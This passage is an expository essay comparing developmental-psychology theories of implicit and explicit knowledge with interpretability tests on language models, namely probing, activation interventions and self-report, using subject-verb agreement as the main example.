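# Psychological levels of explicitness and tests of neural networks by probing, intervention and self-report

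## The question and the three kinds of test

Psychologists call knowledge implicit when it guides what a person does but the person cannot put it into words, and explicit when the person can. Grammar is the usual example. English speakers say "a beautiful small black purse", and most would reject "a small black beautiful purse" (both phrases are from *Investigating Cross-Linguistic Adjective Ordering Tendencies with a Latent-Variable Model*, 2020), but few could state the rule they are following. Linguists have not settled on a rule either. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) traces theories of adjective order back to 1898 and finds that they are still being refined.

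In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) held that every speaker has mastered a grammar without necessarily being aware of its rules, or even able to become aware of them, and that speakers can be wrong about their own competence. He therefore argued that a grammar should describe "what the speaker actually knows, not what he may report about his knowledge".

There are levels of knowledge between being able to do something and being able to explain it. A child may solve a problem correctly long before she can use what she knows for anything else, and may use it flexibly before she can explain it. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that the mind re-represents what it already knows in successive formats, each more widely accessible than the last. She called this representational redescription. Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner instead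 ordered knowledge by which parts of a known fact a person represents.

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, raise the same puzzle. *Black Big Boxes* (2024) found that they too have strong and consistent preferences for the natural order of adjectives. But researchers can record every number inside a network and change any of them mid-calculation, which no psychologist can do with a child. This access allows two kinds of test, in which researchers either read information out of the internal states or alter those states to see what follows. The third kind of test is to ask the model. The question is whether the psychologists' steps from doing to saying correspond to anything these tests measure.

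A system can behave as a rule describes without knowing the rule. A cyclist who rounds a corner moves as certain equations of physics describe, but nobody credits her with knowing the equations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses this example to ask why anyone should credit speakers with knowing the rules that describe their speech. The philosopher Martin Davies answered with a notion of tacit knowledge, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs perfectly. Its behaviour may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat". Testing it on a picture of a dog with slitted pupils but without pointy ears would show which rule fits its behaviour, but not whether it has tacit knowledge of that rule.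 Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that produces the behaviour in the way the rule describes. Davies thought neural networks could not meet that condition. Budding argues that language models can, based on what happens inside them.

### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The standard version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so the vector for a verb can then contain information about a subject six words earlier. The other part, a multilayer perceptron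 (MLP), works on each position separately.

A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. If $h_l$ is the vector at some position on entering layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is what attention contributes and $m_l$ what the MLP contributes. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, because each part of the network takes its input from the total and adds its output back. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

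Subject-verb agreement is an example of this arrangement. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) examined a model from Google's Gemma family on sentences whose next word is a verb. One attention head (a unit of the attention part) in layer 13 adds a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural to the residual stream at the last position, along a single direction. Neurons in later MLPs respond to this signal, and the model chooses a singular or plural verb accordingly.

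After the last layer the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities: the probability of token $w$ is $e^{\ell_w}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\ell_v}$ over all tokens $v$. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

$$\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is}) = \ell_{\text{are}} - \ell_{\text{is}}$$

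The difference on the right is a logit margin, which measures the model's preference between two answers without asking the model to report it. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, scored subject-verb agreement with a version that covers two tenses, $(\ell_{\text{are}} + \ell_{\text{were}}) - (\ell_{\text{is}} + \ell_{\text{was}})$, which increases as the model favours plural verbs more strongly.

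The vectors that the layers add depend on the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its vectors. The weights start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for the token that comes next, and an algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times, without anyone ever entering a rule of grammar, and the weights then stay fixed. BERT's training differs only in that the model fills in words blanked out of the middle of a sentence.

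Training rewards correct outputs but doesn't determine how a network computes them. Schiffman trained three small transformers from different random starts to predict sequences of four symbols in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before. All three came close to the best possible accuracy. Their weights had almost nothing in common, so comparing weights alone would have missed a similarity between the networks. In each one, accuracy fell to chance when Schiffman removed a three-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional activation, and held up when Schiffman kept only that part.

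### Knowledge in the weights, information in the activations

In the sentence "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb has to agree with "author", although the plural "teachers" is closer. *Under the Hood* (2018) calls such misleading nouns attractors. A model that gets the verb right has two things that might be called knowledge. Its weights contain whatever makes it follow the subject and ignore the attractor, in this sentence and in every other. While it processes this sentence, its activations also contain the information that this subject is singular, which is gone when the model processes the next text.

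Psychological accounts of explicitness are often about lasting representations. For example, a child who has mastered grammatical agreement still has the rule when she is asleep. A probe, the standard tool for reading a network's internal states, detects temporary representations. A researcher who recovers "singular" from an activation has found something the rule operates on, but this doesn't show whether the network also represents the rule. That is hard to check by inspecting the weights because, as Budding points out, single weights do not generally correspond to single rules.

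Researchers can also alter what the weights store. Budding describes a case in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to place the tower in Berlin. The edited model's answer to a question about walking to the tower included passing the Brandenburg Gate. Such an edit persists across texts, whereas a change to an activation lasts for a single run.

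### Three tests

**Probing.** A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. To look for subject number, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and position, labels each one singular or plural, and fits weights $w$ and a threshold $b$ so that $w \cdot h > b$ for the plurals and not for the singulars. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activations appear to carry the information in a linearly decodable form, meaning that a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to extract it. This does not show that the network itself extracts the information. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, warn that a probe may have picked up a pattern that has no influence on behaviour.

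**Intervention.** Here the researcher changes an activation during a run and watches what happens downstream. Hao and Linzen did this to BERT, starting from a probe for subject number. They took the direction that the probe had learned, erased it from the data, trained another probe on what remained, and went on until they had up to eight directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$. Then they altered the activations:

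$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ measures how far $h$ extends along $b_j$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 deletes the number information, and setting it to 2 or more pushes the activation over to the opposite number. Before the change BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time. After a strong push ($\alpha = 5$, eight directions) at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong one 84.6% of the time. Mere damage would have left it guessing, at about 50%. A model that is wrong five times out of six is behaving as if the subject had the other number. Predictions for words other than nouns and verbs did not suffer when the researchers changed those words' activations along the number directions, whereas changes along random directions made them far worse.

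On its face, a result like this shows causal use, because changing what carries the information changes the output in the way one would expect from its content. The finding also extends beyond BERT. Schiffman found a single axis for agreement in each of six language models, and flipping it inverted grammatical number throughout the text they generated. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Hao and Linzen concede that their method could never prove that BERT does not use some linear encoding, because the search for directions may have missed it.

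The third test is **self-report**, which means asking the model. Strictly, a self-report answers a question about the model's own knowledge or state, while "Is this sentence acceptable in English?" is about the sentence. Linguists often ask people the second kind of question and treat the answers as evidence of what they know. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether this works for models. For pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, they measured which sentence each of 21 models found more probable, then asked the same model which was better. Both methods beat chance, but they agreed with each other only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those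 of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start.

A correct answer by itself shows that the model can state the right thing, but not that the statement comes from whatever drives the model's choice of words. The model may have learned to judge sentences from grammar lessons in its training text, just as a student of Latin can recite a rule that she doesn't use when she talks.

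In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) is less willing to dismiss models' answers. He notes that Song and colleagues rely on null results, and that even if they are right, reading a sentence and producing one could draw on different knowledge, with neither kind inferior. His own experiments tested whether 17 models can tell which word in a sentence should carry the stress. Probabilities beat chance in every model, while direct questions mostly failed in the small ones, as a psychologist would expect if doing comes before saying. In some larger models, direct questions were more accurate than probabilities, by a wide margin in the Gemma 4 family, where the best model reached 95.3%. These models seem able to say where the stress belongs without applying it. Pasternak's explanation, which is probably right, is that models seldom put words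 in bold or capitals unprompted, so their probabilities understate what they have learned about stress. When he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, the probabilities lost more accuracy than the forced choices did, as he had predicted.

### The one-to-one mapping

Put the psychological levels beside the tests and a pairing suggests itself. In Karmiloff-Smith's version of the levels it would run like this:

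| Level | In a person | Proposed counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| I (implicit) | Knowledge works inside one procedure and is not available to other parts of the mind | The output is right, but a probe cannot recover the information |
| E1 | Available to other processes, not conscious | A probe recovers the information, or an intervention shows that the network uses it |
| E2 | Conscious, not verbal | No obvious counterpart |
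| E3 | Open to verbal report | The model reports it |

The mapping is a hypothesis reconstructed from several existing ways of speaking, and no single source states all of it. The closest published scheme is in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. It sorts ideas of representation into three levels: an internal state carries information, the information is useful or in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. The paper reports that neuroscientists often call information "explicit" when one further plausible step of processing can read it out, with linear decoding as the common stand-in. This is very close to the E1 row. But the scheme has no place for self-report, and it classifies how researchers talk about representation without making any claim about stages of knowledge. It also separates two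 things that the E1 row joins with an "or", since information can be easy to decode without the system using it.

Other papers draw the line between implicit and explicit differently. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) defines implicit knowledge as whatever one could compute, on a fixed budget, from the probabilities a model assigns, and contrasts it with what the model can report. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) counts everything that exists only in a model's weights or activations as implicit, and reserves "explicit" for knowledge in a separate medium that others can read, cite and revise. In this sense, the subject number in Hao and Linzen's study is implicit however well a probe decodes it, though it is explicit in the neuroscientists' sense. Both descriptions of BERT can be correct because they define the terms differently.

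Subject-verb agreement is already a somewhat difficult case for the mapping. Subject number in BERT is linearly decodable and the model uses it, so it passes both tests in the E1 row. Yet choosing the right verb form without being able to say how is one of the best examples of implicit knowledge in psychology and linguistics. Either the mapping puts a textbook case on the wrong level, or only the temporary fact that a particular subject is singular has reached E1, while the rule that uses it stays in the weights at Level I.

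## Levels of explicitness in developmental and cognitive psychology

Whether subject-verb agreement is on the wrong level depends on what determines the level of a piece of knowledge. For Karmiloff-Smith, it is which other mental processes can access the knowledge, and whether speech is one of them. For Dienes and Perner, it is how much of the known fact a person represents, from a bare property such as "cat" up to "I know that this is a cat". The two accounts disagree about some cases, but they are easy to treat as one theory because they agree about many ordinary ones.

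### Redescription after mastery

Karmiloff-Smith developed her account in response to two others, and she rejects part of each in her *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), a summary of her 1992 book. Jean Piaget, in whose Geneva group she trained, described childhood as a series of stages, each of which changes how a child thinks about nearly everything. Karmiloff-Smith thinks that change across all domains at once is rare. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that people are born with modules, special-purpose systems for jobs such as parsing speech, and that the rest of the mind can use a module's output but cannot inspect its workings. She accepts that infants have some innate predispositions, which focus their attention, but argues that modules form gradually during development.

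On her account, a new skill starts at Level I as a procedure, a sequence of steps that runs to its end once triggered. The mind stores each procedure separately. A procedure may contain a lot of information, but no other process can pick out part of it or connect it with part of another procedure. She gives the example of a beginning pianist, who after enough practice can play a piece straight through but has to go back to the beginning if interrupted and can't yet play variations on it.

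Redescription then produces a second, more compressed representation of the same knowledge, at Level E1, that other processes can use. In Karmiloff-Smith's example of a zebra, the eyes deliver an intricate pattern of light and dark. Redescribing it as "striped animal" discards most of that detail but lets a person see what a zebra has in common with a zebra crossing, the British name for a striped pedestrian crossing. This need not be conscious. Conscious access comes at E2, as when someone can sketch a problem that she can't describe. At E3, the format is close enough to language for her to report what she knows. The earlier representations survive, so an adult who can explain a skill still has the Level I procedure and can run it when she needs to be quick.

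Karmiloff-Smith thought that redescription begins when a child has stopped failing, whereas many theories of learning explain change as a response to failure. The child first learns from the outside world until she gets things right consistently, which Karmiloff-Smith calls behavioural mastery. The child's own representations then become the main influence on what she does, and her performance may get worse, because she applies a simple new idea and disregards the evidence against it. Eventually she reconciles the idea with the evidence. A child goes through this cycle separately for each domain, and even for small areas within a domain, such as pronouns within language, so the same six-year-old can be at Level I for one skill and at E3 for another.

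Karmiloff-Smith's 1986 paper *From Meta-processes to Conscious Access* includes evidence from the grammar of French, which uses the same word, *un* or *une*, for "a" and "one". Young French speakers use it correctly in both senses. Later, some of them start to say *une de voiture* for "one car" and keep *une voiture* for "a car", an error that eventually disappears. Adults don't talk like that, so the children are unlikely to have copied it. Karmiloff-Smith proposes that they began with two unconnected procedures that happened to produce the same word, and then registered, though not consciously, that the word had two meanings.

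### Balancing blocks

The best-known evidence comes from an earlier study by Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder, *If You Want to Get Ahead, Get a Theory* (1974). They asked children between about four and nine to balance each block in a set on a narrow bar. Some blocks balanced at the midpoint. Others were visibly heavier at one end, and some had a hidden weight, so they looked regular but balanced off-centre.

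The youngest children, aged four and five, did well. They treated each block as a new problem, sliding it along the bar, feeling which way it was tipping and correcting until it stayed up. Children of six and seven did worse. They put every block down at its midpoint, which worked for the regular ones. When a weighted block fell off, many of them put it back at the midpoint more carefully, and eventually said the task was impossible. Children of eight and nine balanced all the types of block, as the youngest had, but they took the weight into account.

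Karmiloff-Smith regarded the dip in performance at age six as progress. The six-year-old has an idea, that things balance in the middle, and applies it to blocks she has never handled, while the four-year-old has no such idea to apply beyond the block she is holding. Since the six-year-old often can't state her idea, Karmiloff-Smith placed it at E1. The idea is also false, and it leads the child to ignore what she could feel with her hands.

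If this is right, correct performance alone can't show what level a child has reached, because the four-year-old and the nine-year-old both succeed. Wrong performance doesn't show a lower level either, because some errors come from knowing more. This fits poorly with the mapping, whose first row pairs Level I with correct output and omits such errors.

It is unclear whether the dip is real. Horst Krist and two colleagues returned to the task in *Children's Block Balancing Revisited* (2005), subtitled "No evidence for representational redescription". Karen Pine and David Messer, in *What Children Do and What Children Know* (1999), found the theory more useful but needed more levels than Karmiloff-Smith had provided. One of their groups could balance only symmetrical beams, like her six-year-olds, but these children could also explain their false idea that a beam has to go in the middle. A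 child can therefore put an idea into words before she has a mature understanding, and her explanation can match what she is doing even when both are mistaken.

### Drawing a man who does not exist

Drawing suits Karmiloff-Smith's purposes because an experimenter can watch the order in which a child draws. By age five, most children can draw a man quickly, and they tend to draw his parts in a habitual sequence. If that sequence is a Level I procedure, they should be able to make only changes that don't interrupt it.

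In *Constraints on Representational Change* (1990), Karmiloff-Smith asked children between about four and ten to draw a house and then a house that doesn't exist, and to do the same for a man and an animal. Children of all ages found something to change. Those aged four to six mostly changed the size or shape of a part or left a part out, and they tended to leave out parts they usually drew towards the end. Those aged eight to ten also put parts in the wrong place, added extra ones, or borrowed them from another category, and made these changes in the middle of a drawing as well as at the end.

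The younger children might not have thought of such changes, so Karmiloff-Smith asked some five-year-olds to draw a house with wings and a man with two heads. They had little trouble with the house, since the wings can be added once it is finished. The man was much harder. After drawing the second head, most of them continued the sequence and gave it its own body.

Later researchers have disputed this result. Zhi, Thomas and Robinson (1997), in *Drawing a Man with Two Heads*, reported that even preschool children could do the task when they understood what the experimenter had in mind. If so, the original difficulty may have been with an odd request. Spensley and Taylor's *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility* (1999) and *Rigidity in Children's Drawings and Its Relation with Representational Change* (2003), by Claire Barlow and colleagues, found children's drawing sequences less rigid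 than the theory predicts.

A defender of the theory can fairly reply that its levels depend on mastery, not age, so a four-year-old who easily draws a man with two heads may have redescribed her procedure early. But without independent evidence of when redescription happened, a flexible drawing always counts as E1 and a rigid one as Level I, so no drawing could count against the theory. It seems safe to say that older children make more kinds of change than younger ones, but the rigid procedure that was supposed to explain this trend is much less certain.

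### Evidence for the conscious levels

A study of words separates E1 from verbal knowledge more clearly. Many young children say that "the" isn't a word when asked directly. In *Rethinking Metalinguistic Awareness* (1996), Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues told children a story, paused now and then, and asked for the last word the storyteller had said. Children of four and five could often do this even when the word was "the", which required them to pick it out of the speech as a unit. They therefore had some knowledge that "the" is a word, and a process other than ordinary talking and listening could use that knowledge, although children's answers to the direct question did not reveal it.

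E2, where knowledge is conscious but not verbal, has much weaker support. Karmiloff-Smith acknowledged in her 1992 book that no research had addressed it directly, and for most purposes she merged it with E3. Gestures are perhaps the best candidate for this kind of knowledge. Church and Goldin-Meadow, in *The Mismatch between Gesture and Speech as an Index of Transitional Knowledge* (1986), asked children whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it into a container of a different shape. Some children talked only about the height of the water while their hands indicated the width. These children gained more from instruction than children whose gestures matched their words. They clearly had knowledge that they expressed in gesture but not in speech. That knowledge may not have been conscious, though, in which case the gestures are evidence for E1. The cell beside E2 in the mapping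 is therefore empty because of a gap in the psychology as well as a lack of tests for networks.

### The parts of a known fact

Dienes and Perner published their theory in 1999 as *A Theory of Implicit and Explicit Knowledge*. They begin with what it takes to represent something. In a later restatement, *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, they argue that correlation is not enough. Suppose a group of neurons in someone's brain fires when he sees a cat, and also when he sees a skunk on a dark night. If the firing represented whatever it correlates with, it would represent "a cat or a skunk on a dark night", and he could never be wrong. Dienes and Perner follow the philosopher Fred Dretske, who holds that a state represents cats if its function, acquired through evolution or learning, is to indicate cats. On this view, the firing on the dark night misrepresents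 the skunk as a cat.

On their definition, a distinction is explicit if the system has a different internal state for each side of it. Anything else the representation conveys is implicit. Their example is a device that goes into one state when a cat is in front of its sensors and another when a dog is, so the difference between cat and dog is explicit. The device also indicates that *this* is a cat, but its state doesn't vary with which animal "this" is, so that part is implicit. Similarly, the angle of a honeybee's dance varies with the direction of the nectar, so the direction is explicit, but the fact that the dance is about nectar is implicit.

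Content is implicit in this sense only if it is necessary for the explicit part to have the meaning it has, so not everything that follows from what a person knows is implicit. In *Deconstructing RTK*, a reply to commentators on their theory, Perner and Dienes (1999) gave the example of a mathematician who knows Peano's axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, but does not thereby implicitly know all the mathematics that follows from them. This notion is far narrower than the one in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*.

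Knowing that this is a cat has six parts, and each can be implicit or explicit. The table lists the distinction a system has to register for each part to be explicit.

| Part | What the system must tell apart | Content at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Property | a cat from a dog | "cat" |
| Individual | this animal from that one | "cat" and "this one", not yet connected |
| Predication | this one being the cat from that one being the cat | "this is a cat" |
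| Factuality | a cat that is really there now from one in a story or in the past | "it is a fact that this is a cat" |
| Attitude | knowing this from guessing or wishing it | "this is a cat" is something known |
| Holder | my knowing it from someone else's knowing it | "I know that this is a cat" |

To show how little the bottom row requires, Dienes and Perner borrow the naming game from the philosopher Peter Strawson's book *Individuals* (1959). An animal appears and the player calls out "cat". She needs one internal state for cats and another for dogs. She does not need to keep track of which animal she is naming, because there is only one in front of her and her audience can see it. Her utterance tells them that this is a cat, but she only has to represent the "cat" part of that fact.

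If there are two animals and the player has only the states "cat" and "dog", both states are active and she can't tell anyone which animal is which. Adding states for "this one" and "that one" is not enough, because all four states would be active whichever animal was the cat. She also has to attach "cat" to one animal and "dog" to the other, which is predication. Perner and Dienes point out that early vision registers properties separately and binds them to objects later, so a property might sometimes reach later processing without the object it belongs to.

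Suppose the player sees this animal as a cat but is watching a film. She has to represent whether there really is a cat, and when. Dienes and Perner think that memory depends on this step, because to recollect an event one has to represent it as past. She may still not represent her attitude towards the fact. If she represents it as known and not just guessed, the attitude is explicit. If she also represents the knowledge as hers, which is called self-attribution, the holder is explicit too.

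Dienes and Perner group the possibilities into three main types, in which a person represents only the content, the content and the attitude, or the content, the attitude and the holder. In the first type, she may represent only part of the content. They think the most important kind of implicit knowledge is the kind in which only the property is explicit, and that it occurs in blindsight. Patients with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter presents a square or a circle there and makes them guess which it was, they are reliably right. Dienes and Perner see no evidence that such a patient represents anything beyond "square" or "circle". On this reading, her report that she saw nothing is sincere, because she doesn't represent that there was an object there.

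### Does each step require the ones below?

The three types follow from a rule that making a higher part explicit requires making the lower parts explicit too. The rule is hard to deny for the parts near the top, because a person cannot represent herself as knowing a fact without representing the fact, or represent something as a fact without representing that thing.

The order of the lower levels is open to dispute. The commentator Barber invented a version of the naming game in which one of several individuals lights up at each turn, and the player says which one it is. She doesn't represent the property of being lit up, because she can rely on her audience to take her answer as referring to whichever individual is lit. Here the individual is explicit and the property is implicit, which reverses the hierarchy's order.

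Perner and Dienes call this an intriguing counterexample but answer that it works only for unusual properties. Being highlighted is less a feature of the object than a way of directing the player's attention to it, so she doesn't need to represent the highlighting. She must still represent some other property to pick the individual out. That seems right, but it concedes that whether a part can stay implicit depends on how the situation leads the observer to the object. The order of the lowest steps therefore can't be inferred from the structure of a sentence, though Perner and Dienes had claimed only a partial hierarchy.

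Several commentators complained that the scheme is too linguistic. Subjects and predicates belong to sentences, and it isn't obvious that animals or infants have them. Perner and Dienes accept some of the blame, since they started from the most elaborate human knowledge and worked down. But they argue that predication requires only enough structure to link a property to the thing that has it, and that the property could be an image. Most people can recognise many faces whose details they couldn't describe. An animal that can bind a value to a variable is predicating, whether or not it has a language. They cite Dickinson's research on whether rats represent their own goals as an example of investigating such questions without words. They say one purpose of their analysis is to allow experiments that don't rely on linguistic competence.

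Developmental psychologists raised a different objection in *A developmental theory of implicit and explicit knowledge?* (1999). The paper calls Dienes and Perner's theory potentially viable as an account of increasingly explicit knowledge, but objects that they do not map their levels onto the changes of the first years of life, when children learn to categorize things and begin to understand other minds. Karmiloff-Smith's theory has the advantage here, whatever the strength of her evidence, because she says when a child should move up a level and what should happen to the child's behaviour. Dienes and Perner give an order in which the levels depend on one another. Seeing a child go through the levels in that order would be weak evidence for their theory, because their analysis allows hardly any other order.

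### Higher-order thought

Dienes and Perner also connect their top level with consciousness, using the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory. On this theory, a mental state is conscious if the person has a suitable thought about being in that state. For example, a woman who sees the word "butter" flashed by an experimenter sees it consciously if she also thinks "I see that the word is butter". Fully explicit knowledge requires almost exactly this kind of thought, so full explicitness and consciousness occur together.

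Dienes and Perner had promised to explain explicit knowledge by explicit representation. In the commentary *What's Really Doing the Work Here?*, the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie thought that much of the explanation came instead from Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory. Someone who rejects that theory has no reason to think that the top of the hierarchy is conscious, or that everything below it isn't.

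Dienes and Perner acknowledge this dependence in the later restatement. They say that they need both their own distinction and a theory of consciousness, and that they find Rosenthal's appealing for its simplicity and elegance. They also describe a case in which a thought about one's own state isn't enough to make that state conscious. A woman in an experiment on subliminal perception isn't aware of seeing anything, but notices that "butter" comes easily to mind and infers that she must have seen the word. She now represents herself as having seen it. Under Rosenthal's theory, this doesn't make her seeing conscious, because the thought has to appear unmediated and she reached it by conscious inference.

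So O'Brien and Opie are right that the hierarchy does not explain consciousness by itself. It can still be used to classify what a person represents, and that may be enough for work on neural networks, since a researcher can ask whether a system represents its own knowing without first settling whether it is conscious. Dienes and Perner themselves describe an imaginary robot and see no reason in advance to think it would be conscious of everything its circuits represent.

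### Levels of access and levels of content

The two accounts differ widely on the player of the naming game who correctly says "cat" aloud. If speech is the criterion, her knowledge of the animal's kind is at the most accessible level. On Dienes and Perner's hierarchy, it is at the lowest level, because she need not represent anything beyond the property. The same applies to the blindsight patient who says "square."

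The accounts also diverge in the other direction. Perner and Dienes allow that a person can represent herself as knowing that an object has a certain property, yet be unable to say what the property is because she has no concept for it. Her knowledge is at the top of their hierarchy but only at E2 on Karmiloff-Smith's scale.

Karmiloff-Smith therefore defines levels by how widely a content can be accessed, while Dienes and Perner define them by what content is represented. In practice, access and content often change together. The four-year-old who balances blocks by feel does not hold the thought that things balance in the middle, even in a less accessible format. Redescription gave the six-year-old this new and false generalisation, as well as wider access to what was already represented. Conversely, a person who represents more of a fact can usually do more with it.

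The two accounts are most alike in how they treat compound properties. Someone might represent "red triangle" with a single state that has no separate parts for "red" and "triangle". Perner and Dienes call the structure of such a property implicit, and they cite an experiment by Roberts and MacLeod (1995), who trained people to recognise examples of a category such as red triangles, then showed them shapes without colour. People who had learned with full attention could pick out a triangle as a possible member of the category, but people who had been distracted during training did this poorly. They had learned the combination without being able to use its parts. Their representation fits Dienes and Perner's definition because it does not distinguish the parts, and it is also a Level I representation because other processes cannot access those parts.

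The two definitions lead to different experiments on neural networks. If levels are levels of access, a researcher keeps the content fixed and changes the kind of test. For subject number, the tests would check whether the model picks the right verb, whether another computation can also use the number, and whether the model can say that the subject is singular. If levels are levels of content, the researcher can keep the same kind of test and change what it looks for. One probe could be trained to detect whether an activation carries "singular" at all, and another to detect whether it assigns "singular" to the author and "plural" to the teachers in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". Further probes could try to distinguish a sentence that the model treats as fact from the same sentence in a story, what the model knows from what it is guessing, and its own knowledge from that of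 a character it is writing about.

The mapping takes its rows from Karmiloff-Smith, but self-report is ambiguous between the two accounts. A model that correctly answers "singular" when asked whether a subject is singular or plural has expressed a content in words, but it may represent no more of the fact than the player who calls out "cat". The sentence "I know that the subject is singular" mentions every part of the hierarchy, but a model can produce it because such sentences are common in its training text, without having any internal state that distinguishes knowing from guessing. Asking the model again could not show whether it has such a state, but a probe for the state or an intervention on it could.

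## Whether linear decodability marks a level of explicitness

The mapping places any information that a probe can recover at Level E1. Neuroscientists do call linearly decodable information "explicit", but they are describing the format of a code. Karmiloff-Smith's E1 depends instead on which parts of a mind can use what it knows.

### What a linear probe can read

Written out for an activation $h$ of $n$ numbers, a linear probe's answer to a yes-or-no question is

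$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n > b \\ \text{no} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A simple way to choose the weights is to average the activations for each answer and subtract one average from the other. Another is to search for the weights that give the smallest errors on labelled examples. Either way, the probe can't make the effect of $h_1$ depend on the value of $h_2$.

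A neuron does roughly the same thing. It adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. This is why neuroscientists care about linear decoding. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) explains that if a weighted sum can extract some information from a pattern of brain activity, a single downstream neuron that receives enough of the pattern could extract it too.

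Vision is the standard example. When someone looks at a photograph of a cat, the signals leaving her retina must contain the information that it is a cat, since her brain has no other source for it. But a change of angle or lighting alters the whole pattern of signals, and the patterns for cats and dogs are so entangled that no weighted sum separates them. Several stages later, in the inferotemporal cortex of primates, a linear decoder can recover what kind of object the animal is looking at. The stages in between change the format of the information about the object without adding to it.

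Kriegeskorte and Douglas require researchers to test a linear decoder on cats and dogs that were not in the training set. With only one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, a linear decoder will succeed even on the retina, because any two images produce different patterns. Using more photographs doesn't help if the researcher tests the decoder on the same ones, since it has a weight for every response channel and can fit those particular images.

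### Explicitness relative to a reader

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh gave a more general version of this idea in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990). On his view, information is explicit to the extent that a system can retrieve it with little effort. In a printed telephone directory, for example, names and numbers are equally visible, but finding a person's number takes seconds, while finding the owner of a number could take days. The directory therefore represents a person's number more explicitly than a number's owner.

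Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the dependence on a reader into a measure. Let $X$ be what the reader sees and $Y$ what it has to predict, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of readers, such as all linear ones. A reader $f$ that sees $x$ assigns a probability $f[x](y)$ to each answer $y$. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which is small for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident mistake. The best average penalty that any reader in the class can achieve is

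$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

and the usable information is the improvement over readers from the same class that see nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, this equals Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable tells about another. For weaker readers, the two can differ greatly. Encrypted messages contain a lot of Shannon information about an enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but almost none that an ordinary reader can use. Decrypting the messages increases the usable information but not the Shannon information, which no processing of a signal can increase. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly points out that computing features from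 raw data makes existing information more usable without creating any.

A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each on (1) or off (0), with all four combinations equally frequent. Its task is to detect whether exactly one is on.

| $a$ | $b$ | Exactly one on? | $h = \max(0, a+b-1)$ | $a + b - 2h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
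| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

A linear reader given only $a$ and $b$ cannot get all four cases right. Its weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ would each have to exceed the threshold $t$ for it to output "yes" when only one input is on, so their sum would exceed $2t$. That sum would also have to be at most $t$ for it to output "no" when both are on. Both conditions can hold only if $t$ is negative, but then the reader wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are off. It can get at most three of the four cases right (75%), for instance by outputting "yes" whenever $a + b$ exceeds one half.

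We now add a unit $h$ that is on only when both inputs are on, which is the kind of operation an MLP unit performs. The sum $a + b - 2h$ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so a linear reader is always right. An unlimited reader gains no new information from $h$, because $h$ is computed from $a$ and $b$.

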